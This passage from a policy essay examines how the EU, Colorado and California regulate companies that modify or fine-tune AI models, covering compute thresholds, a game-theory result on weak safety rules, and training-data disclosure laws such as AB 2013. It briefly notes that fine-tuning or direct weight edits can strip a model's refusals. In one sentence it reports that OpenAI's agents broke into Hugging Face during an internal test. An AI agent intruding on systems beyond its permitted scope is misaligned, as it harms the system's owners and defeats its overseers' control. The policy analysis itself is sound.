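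SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator having enough staff. A private lawsuit can reach a startup that no official has heard of, but only after the harm has happened, and a startup with no money can't pay much compensation.

### When a modifier becomes responsible for the model

The hiring startup is responsible for its tool because it chose a sensitive use. But many modified models have no particular use, and for these the European Commission again relies on computing power. The AI Act puts some duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose model, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the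 computing power that went into the original. Its duties then generally cover only the modification.

The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens, shows how high this threshold is. When the whole model is fine-tuned, each token takes about as much computing as it did in the original training, so the ratio of fine-tuning tokens to original training tokens is about the same as the ratio of computing used.

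| Change to the model | Tokens | Share of original computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 short examples | 50,000 | 0.0000003% |
| Fine-tuning on a startup's hiring data | 100 million | 0.0006% |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 4 billion | 0.02% |
| Reaching the Commission's line | 6 trillion | 33% |

Crossing the threshold would cost about $2.4 million at the chip prices used earlier for training runs. Yet training on 100 harmless examples can badly damage a model's refusals, and some tools for making uncensored models change the weights directly, without further training. The rule could therefore miss someone who removes every safeguard in a few minutes but cover a company that spends millions making the model safer.

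The one-third threshold also rises with the amount of compute used to train the original model. If a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, another company could use 6 × 10^25 to modify it and stay below the threshold. That is six times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk.

When a modifier can't find out how much computing the original model took, as is often the case, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for others. For an ordinary model, the threshold is then a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which would cost only around $70,000. Modifiers of an ordinary model whose developer keeps its figures secret may therefore face a much lower threshold than modifiers of a well-documented one. Even so, the distillation in the table would need to be about 40 times larger to reach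 that lower threshold.

The Commission probably accepted these gaps deliberately. Williams and colleagues note that, before the guidelines came out, the AI Office had indicated that it expected them to cover very few downstream developers. A low threshold would have turned thousands of hobbyists and small firms into legal providers, most of them harmless. But this problem arises because the threshold measures how much computing a modification took. A rule could instead apply to anyone who offers a modified model to the public after removing its refusals or training it for a dangerous skill, however little computing they used.

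### Three ways to deal with modification

Williams and colleagues set out three options for policymakers in the EU and Britain, assuming that original developers will face some regulation anyway.

| Option | Examples | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | They test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents | The duty falls on whoever made the change | There are a great many of them, and some lack the access or information to test properly |
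| Regulate original developers | They add safeguards and restrict some modifications | They are few and usually well resourced | They can't predict every modification and may restrict harmless ones |
| Rely on liability and guidance | Governments clarify who is liable for harm and publish good practice | The rules stay narrow | It may not be enough |

They recommend combining the three in stages. Governments should publish voluntary guidance for both groups now. When governments regulate original developers, they should include duties to reduce the risks from modification. They should also monitor downstream developers and be ready to add targeted duties for those who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

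This order makes sense for models that developers offer only through online services, because the original developer can refuse or monitor a modification. The case for it is weaker for open-weight models. Their safeguards have repeatedly failed against people determined to modify the models, so the strongest ones may already meet the condition for the last stage. The original developer can still withhold the weights, but a rule that pushed it to do so would also affect every honest user.

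Colorado's law includes a version of the liability option. In discrimination lawsuits over automated decisions, courts must divide liability between developer and customer according to each one's share of the fault. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This should protect a small startup from a large customer that tries to make it pay for everything. The law gives little protection against dangers such as cyberattacks, where the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

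### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A rule for downstream developers can also change how carefully the original developer works. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* examines this with a game between a regulator, a generalist that trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it. They move in a fixed order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one firm or both.
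2. The firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings it to safety level g.
4. The specialist adapts it and brings the product to a final level f, which can't be below g.

Either firm can withdraw, and then neither earns anything. In the paper's simplest example, customers pay only for safety, so the revenue is f. The generalist spends g² and the specialist spends (f − g)². If they split the revenue equally, the generalist's profit is f/2 − g² and the specialist's is f/2 − (f − g)².

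Without regulation, each firm adds safety until the cost of adding more would exceed its half of the extra revenue. Each firm stops at 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's current 0.5. The generalist can then spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist would earn 0.245 − 0.2401, or about 0.005, which is still better than pulling out. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

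The table adds three other rules, with the revenue still divided equally.

| Rule | Generalist's safety | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

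With these numbers, a rule for the specialist alone backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by continuing as before. Above 0.5, the rule improves safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. A rule covering both firms gives the same safety as the strict rule for the specialist alone and leaves both better off than with no rule. Each firm wanted the other to do more work from the start, but neither could trust the other to do it without a law.

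The paper proves that, with costs of this kind, some weak minimum will backfire under any division of revenue that gives each firm a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the generalist's share is larger. In another example, with one generalist and three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe.

The revenue condition often fails when a startup builds on open weights. Alibaba normally gets no share of what the hiring startup earns, so it has no reason to adjust its safety work to the startup's legal duties. The theoretical model fits better when a startup pays OpenAI or Anthropic to use an AI model online. Even then, a large lab is unlikely to cut its safety work because of one group of regulated customers, since all its other customers use the same AI model.

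The game also assumes that customers pay for safety. They pay for a hiring tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they may pay nothing extra for a model that refuses to help someone else make a weapon. In the simple version of the game, firms would provide none of that safety without regulation, so no minimum could reduce it.

Another assumption is that the specialist can replace whatever the generalist leaves out. But a startup can't filter the original training data, for example. If the law required a level of safety that depended on such filtering, and the supplier hadn't done it, the startup would have to pull out and the supplier would lose a customer.

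Finally, the game models minimum safety standards. A rule that only requires a startup to describe its product doesn't guarantee any level of safety, so a generalist that cuts safety can't count on the startup to compensate. The result therefore applies more to the EU's high-risk duties than to Colorado's notices. The EU reduces the danger of such cuts by also regulating the providers of general-purpose models. Colorado's new law mostly leaves those providers out, but it also demands much less of downstream firms.

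### What use-based rules miss

A use-based rule applies only when someone puts a model to a covered use. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is good at hacking whether or not anyone advertises it for that purpose, and someone who uses it for an attack won't file a notice. Colorado's law also excludes cybersecurity technology from the decisions it covers, so a security firm that trains a model to find software flaws would have no duties under it.

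Internal use is another gap in these rules. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, and Colorado's developer duties exclude companies that build a tool only for themselves. An employer that makes its own hiring tool still has to notify applicants because it uses the tool on them. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was any product or customer. No rule based on declared use would have required OpenAI to give a warning, and none would require one from a startup running agents on a real network.

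A law may cover anonymous and foreign modifiers and still be unenforceable against them. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if people in the EU use their systems' output. German officials therefore have a legal claim against someone abroad who publishes models under a pseudonym, but no practical way to collect a fine.

Use-based rules can still work when nobody knows who modified a model, as long as a local business uses it. Colorado can require a Denver employer to explain its decisions even if an unknown person fine-tuned the model, which gives the employer a reason to buy from a supplier that provides proper documents. But when someone downloads an uncensored model and runs it at home, there is no such business to regulate, except perhaps the website where they found it.

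### Open-source exemptions and hosting sites

People who develop software in the open have objected to laws that assume one company controls a product from start to finish. They won an important change to one such law in California in 2026. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, required operating system providers to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Apple or Microsoft could feasibly do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, often without any user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed some of the code.

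Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that small projects might have to stop serving Californians. Legislators then revised the rules in a follow-up bill, AB 1856. It covers complete consumer products instead of their components, and excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach in its own age law.

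Slater argues that duties should match what a developer knows and controls, not that open-source projects should be free from regulation. On that principle, the developer of an open-weight model shouldn't have to monitor every later user, but could reasonably be required to test the model before release, while the developer still has full control.

Copying California's wording into an AI safety law would be a mistake. Many uncensored models carry licences that allow copying and modification, so the exemption would cover people who remove safeguards as well as volunteers who maintain useful tools. Exempting a Linux project from age checks does little harm because Apple and Microsoft still have to do them. But if a safety law exempted the person who removed a model's refusals, there might be nobody else to regulate.

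Disclosure rules could also place duties on sites that host models for download. There are few large ones, they are easy to find, and they can remove a model or stop recommending it. They also have download counts for each model. California's AB 853, as passed in 2025, will bar hosting sites from knowingly offering a generative AI model that doesn't put the state's required markings in the content it generates, starting in January 2027.

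A safety rule for hosting sites could start by having them ask anyone who uploads a modified model which model it came from, whether the changes removed any refusals, and what tests they ran afterwards. Governments would then know how many modifiers test their work, which they need to know to monitor downstream developers as Williams and colleagues advise. To spare hobbyists, the questions could apply only once a model passed, say, 10,000 downloads.

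Sites could also run a basic test themselves. Giving Sokhansanj's 50 unsafe prompts to all 8,608 models in that collection would produce about 430,000 answers. If producing and judging each answer cost one cent, the total would be around $4,300, though setting up so many models would take a lot of staff time. The test would identify models that no longer refuse, but not which of them are capable enough to be dangerous, so a site would need better tests for the strongest models.

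Hosting duties also have limits. Makers could stop labelling their models as uncensored or move to sites in countries without such rules, and people can share files directly. Strict liability would also push sites to delete security research and other legitimate work. A duty to act on what a site knows, like the one in AB 853, avoids much of this deletion, but it gives sites a reason to avoid checking models closely unless the law also requires some testing. A modest rule for a few large sites wouldn't remove uncensored models from circulation, but it would reach far more modifiers than either SB 53 or the Commission's one-third line.

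## What disclosure costs and changes at a small developer

Even a short questionnaire from a hosting site would take a small developer some time. Requiring answers would be wasteful if good developers published the same information voluntarily and customers inferred that those who didn't were worse. Economists have worked out when this should happen, and their theory also explains why the worst developers often stay silent.

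### Why voluntary disclosure leaves out the worst

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers can't withhold information about quality if publishing it is free and customers can check it. Economists now call this the unravelling result. Suppose the safety of developers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows how safe its own product is, and customers pay a price equal to the safety they expect.

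1. If nobody publishes anything, customers expect the average and pay everyone 0.5. Any developer above 0.5 can earn more by publishing its test results.
2. Once those developers have published, the average among the silent ones is 0.25, so every developer above 0.25 publishes too.
3. The same thing happens at 0.125, and so on, until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain.

A cost of publishing, such as the price of the tests, stops this process early. Suppose publishing costs k, and a developer of quality t earns the same whether it publishes or stays silent. It earns t − k if it publishes and t/2, the average quality of the silent group, if it doesn't. The two are equal when t = 2k, so every developer with quality below 2k stays silent.

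| Cost of publishing (k) | Developers who stay silent | Price a silent developer gets | Developers who would lose money under a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | Bottom 20% | 0.1 | Bottom 10% |
| 0.3 | Bottom 60% | 0.3 | Bottom 30% |
| 0.5 | All | 0.5 | Bottom 50% |

The cost in the table, k, is relative to the value of a good safety record, so k is higher for a small firm running the same tests. Suppose a round of tests costs $30,000. If the best safety record would bring a startup $100,000 a year more than the worst, k is 0.3 and 60% of similar startups stay silent. If the difference is $100 million for a large company, k is 0.0003 and nearly all such companies publish. Customers can therefore infer less from a startup's silence. Some silent startups are better than average, but a large company that publishes nothing either has poor results or has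 some other reason to keep them secret.

The theory supports a mandate for laggards, meaning developers with poor safety, because they are the ones who stay silent. A mandate would also give them a reason to improve. If publishing costs 0.3, a silent developer earns 0.3 whether its quality is 0.05 or 0.55, so a little extra care earns it nothing. If it had to publish, customers would see the difference and pay for it. But developers with quality below 0.3 couldn't earn back the cost of publishing, and would have to improve, close or break the law. If nobody's behaviour changed, the mandate would only move income from worse developers to better ones, while the 60% who were previously silent each paid 0.3 for tests.

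The argument holds only if someone can verify the disclosures and customers respond to them. If developers could claim a quality of 1 without running a test, all of them would, and customers would ignore the claims. If only a share r of customers read the results, developers earn less from publishing, and the cut-off rises from 2k to 2k/r. With a cost of k = 0.1, 20% of developers stay silent if every customer reads the results, 40% do if half of customers read them, and all do if only one in five reads them.

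Customers may not pay more for a model that won't help a stranger build a weapon, so a developer gets almost no commercial reward for publishing weapons-related test results. A mandate could make developers publish them, but this would matter only if officials, insurers or others acted on the results.

### What compliance costs

Few published figures exist for these costs. The clearest comes from *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which compares two ways of checking a chatbot against the EU's AI Act. Experts working by hand took 72 hours, and the researchers' own software cut that to 18 hours and found the same eight problems. The researchers have an obvious interest in reporting a low figure for their software, but much less reason to get the time for manual work wrong.

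At an assumed $150 an hour, the manual audit would cost $10,800 and the automated one $2,700. For a startup that spends $1 million a year, that is 1.1% or 0.3% of its budget. For a company that spends $50 million, even the manual audit is about 0.02%. These figures exclude legal advice and fixing whatever the audit finds, which could easily cost more than the audit. They are also estimates for the EU's law, which requires more than a description of the product.

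The cost of disclosure depends on the number of releases as well as the size of the firm. If a law requires a new statement after every significant change, a startup that fine-tunes its model each month has to write 12 a year. At three hours each, they would cost $5,400, even if the startup had only one product.

David Sacks argues that costs like these favour incumbents, because companies with deeper resources can absorb them more easily than small firms and independent developers can, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was discussing Anthropic's proposed compute threshold, but his point applies more strongly to a duty with no size limit. The article gives no estimate from him of how large the costs would be. As an investor in technology companies, Sacks also has an interest in keeping them low.

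The argument is sound but incomplete. The usual answer is to exempt small firms, as SB 53 mostly does, but this removes the information along with the burden. In the example with a cost of 0.3, the bottom 60% of startups disclose nothing, so officials can't find out whether the firms they exempted are harmless.

Disclosure also has costs that don't shrink as a company grows. A company that describes its training data may help its competitors or give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, and a large company has more secrets and more money to lose. But a startup whose only advantage is an unusual dataset could lose that advantage by naming the source. Evidence can partly settle which of these costs matters most, and California has been running something close to an experiment.

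### California's test of a duty without a size limit

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a developer as anyone who builds or substantially modifies such a system for members of the public, even if the system is free. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works.

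The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, roughly how much data there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The requirement applies to systems released since January 2022. A fine-tuner probably has to describe only its own data, because the law concerns data "used by the developer" for training. A startup building on Qwen has no way to know everything Alibaba used.

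None of the topics AB 2013 requires developers to disclose is about safety testing, so the law can show only whether small developers can comply with a general disclosure duty and whether anyone enforces it. The law also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. A startup that fine-tunes a model only for network defence might therefore be exempt, although its work could be more dangerous than most.

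The large labs complied with short statements. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a much smaller developer, addresses each of the law's 12 topics separately.

| Developer | Amount of data | Sources | Copyrighted material |
|---|---|---|---|
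| OpenAI | Trillions of tokens | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, artificial data | May be included |
| Anthropic | Billions of tokens | Public data, third parties, users, artificial data | May be included |
| Inflection AI | 4 to 5 petabytes | Public, licensed and proprietary datasets | May be included |

Anthropic's figure of "billions" is almost certainly too low. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston estimates that it is off by a factor of at least 10,000, noting that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. An AI-text detector classified Anthropic's whole document as machine-written. Johnston also couldn't find the dates on which Anthropic first used its datasets, which the law requires it to disclose, in either the document or the report on the company's then-newest model. Yet Johnston thinks the document may be the best of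 its kind, because those from OpenAI and xAI are just as vague and shorter.

Other small companies have complied. Recraft's *AB2013 Statement* (2026) covers the firm's own image models but not other companies' models that customers can use on its platform. QuillBot's *How was your training data acquired?* says that some of the writing tool's artificial data came from third-party models, and Inflection mentions "synthetic distilled data". These disclosures are useful because distillation adds so little compute that a compute threshold usually misses it, but neither company names the models that generated the data.

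These examples suggest that smaller companies can manage such a duty, but they don't show how common compliance is. All three firms are established businesses, and nobody appears to have counted how many of the fine-tuners covered by AB 2013 have published anything. In January the law firm Goodwin noted a lack of documentation from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) adds that many developers had apparently been waiting for the large labs' examples and would probably base their own statements on them. If so, a vague statement from a frontier lab lowers the standard for thousands of smaller firms, which is another reason not to regulate trailing developers alone.

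The EU has a similar duty with a more detailed standard template, and small developers have done better there than large ones. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five published summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary in the required form by March 2026, seven months after the duty began. The European Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for noncompliance.

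Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, supported that research, and the sample was only five summaries. The developers who passed had also chosen to work in the open, so they had few secrets to protect. A small company with a private dataset might have found the template much harder to complete. Still, the largest companies could afford the paperwork, so the result suggests that secrecy or legal risk kept them silent.

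### Weak enforcement and a constitutional challenge

AB 2013 sets no penalties and names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations, but if a missing statement counted as one, the penalty would be less than a quarter of the cost of the 72-hour audit. A private person can sue only if the missing disclosure caused them to lose money, which is hard to prove.

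California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It doesn't appear to have brought a case yet, so although the law is in force, small developers have seen no consequence for ignoring it.

xAI, a rich company, fought California's training-transparency law hardest. It sued to block the law, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. An appeals court heard arguments on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28.

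The case could affect small developers that aren't party to it. If the courts decide that the Constitution protects companies from having to publish such summaries, other disclosure laws could be challenged on the same grounds. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which a free-speech organisation opposes xAI, arguing that accurate product information helps people make informed decisions and that the burden on xAI doesn't look excessive.

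### Three disclosure fallacies

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AB 2013's problems are typical of training-data rules. It identifies three fallacies, each a gap between what legislators hope a disclosure will do and what it can do.

A law has a **specification gap** when the information it requires isn't enough to serve its purpose. An artist who wants to know whether a developer used a particular drawing needs a way to search the dataset, and a general description of sources won't help. AB 2013 developed this gap in the legislature, when legislators replaced the required description of the data with a "high-level summary" after companies objected.

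Stricter rules can require information that developers can't supply. AB 412, a stricter California bill, would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. In Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this information often doesn't exist and can't realistically be obtained. A fine-tuner would have even more trouble complying than the original developer, which at least has the data.

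**The enforcement gap** is the difference between requiring a disclosure and making sure it is true. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels this way, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders against misleading labels. Although a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal, nobody can reliably work out from a finished AI model whether its developer listed all the training data.

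**The impact gap** remains even if a disclosure is accurate. Readers may not understand it, or every product may have the same fault, leaving customers no better choice. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After American law made food companies declare sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be punished for a false warning than for a missing one. The "may be included" answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection are much the same, in that they are probably true but readers can't use them to learn how the three companies differ.

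The enforcement and impact gaps correspond to the two conditions of the unravelling result, that someone can verify a disclosure and that readers respond to it. Safety test results should be easier to verify than disclosures about training data. If a startup reports that its model refused 48 of 50 harmful requests, anyone with access to the model can run the same requests again. Getting readers to respond is harder, because most customers of a small business tool will never look at the result.

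### Four lighter designs

A small firm could realistically meet any of four lighter duties.

| Design | What people would learn | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Short standard form | Which model the product is based on, what the developer changed and how it tested the result | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise officials with access to the product |
| Incident reports only | What went wrong, if the developer noticed | Victims, insiders, or officials who can see the developer's records |
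| Reliance on the original developer's tests | How the model behaved before modification | Anyone who can use the original model |
| Publicly funded testing | How the finished product compares with others on the same tests | Outside researchers, if the testers publish their methods and can share access |

A short form works best if it asks questions that a developer can't answer with "may". It could ask whether the modification removed any refusals, and what share of a standard set of harmful requests the model refused before and after. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for the answers, which would let journalists and researchers compare hundreds of firms. Law firms already offer free help with AB 2013 disclosures. Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), for example, includes a questionnaire and a template.

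Forms that only describe a product can leave out its faults. *Governance-as-Code* describes another case, in which a company fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write 3,500 marketing items a day and documented it in a standard form called a model card. Auditors found four problems that were missing from the model card. One was that the wording of beauty-product descriptions varied significantly between demographic groups, and nobody had tested for bias. A form that required test results would have made that omission obvious.

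Officials would also need to check some of the forms and fine false ones heavily enough to deter cheating. Most founders wouldn't weigh the savings from cheating against the risk of a fine, but the rule exists because of the most careless ones. If inventing the results saves a startup $5,000 and officials check 2% of forms, the fine has to exceed $250,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. With a fine of $2,500, cheating would save money even if officials checked every form.

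Incident reports cost a firm almost nothing until something goes wrong. If 1,000 startups each had a 1% chance of a reportable incident in a year, officials would receive about ten reports and could read every one. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, warns that regular filings could become a formality when nothing has changed. Incident reports avoid this danger because firms file them only after an incident. But a startup without proper logs may never notice an incident. Requiring startups to keep basic records of what their AI agents do would help, and would also give investigators something to check after a complaint.

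The cheapest option is for a startup to link to the original developer's published test results and describe its own changes. That is reasonable for a product that only adds a chat window and some instructions to an existing model. If the startup has fine-tuned the model, the original results are a poor substitute for new tests, though running one small public test on both versions would provide much of the missing evidence. For cyberattacks or biology, the original developer's results may be the only ones available.

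Publicly funded testing would give officials the most reliable information, since they wouldn't have to trust the developer. CAISI already tests some open-weight models. If testing cost $10,000 per model, covering the 500 most popular modified models would cost $5 million a year. A product available only online would be harder to test, because its developer can change it the day after the test and the testers would need permission to send it harmful requests.

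Private auditors could do some of this work. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. But if the startup pays the auditor, it bears the fixed cost again, and the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy.

In the unravelling model, free testing also makes nondisclosure a warning sign, because it brings the cost of disclosure close to zero and leaves good startups no reason to withhold their results. A government could therefore begin with a voluntary scheme that offered free tests and published the names of the firms that accepted. Employers and other business customers could then ask a supplier why its name was missing. The scheme would do little about hobbyists who deliberately remove a model's refusals, since their users want that result.
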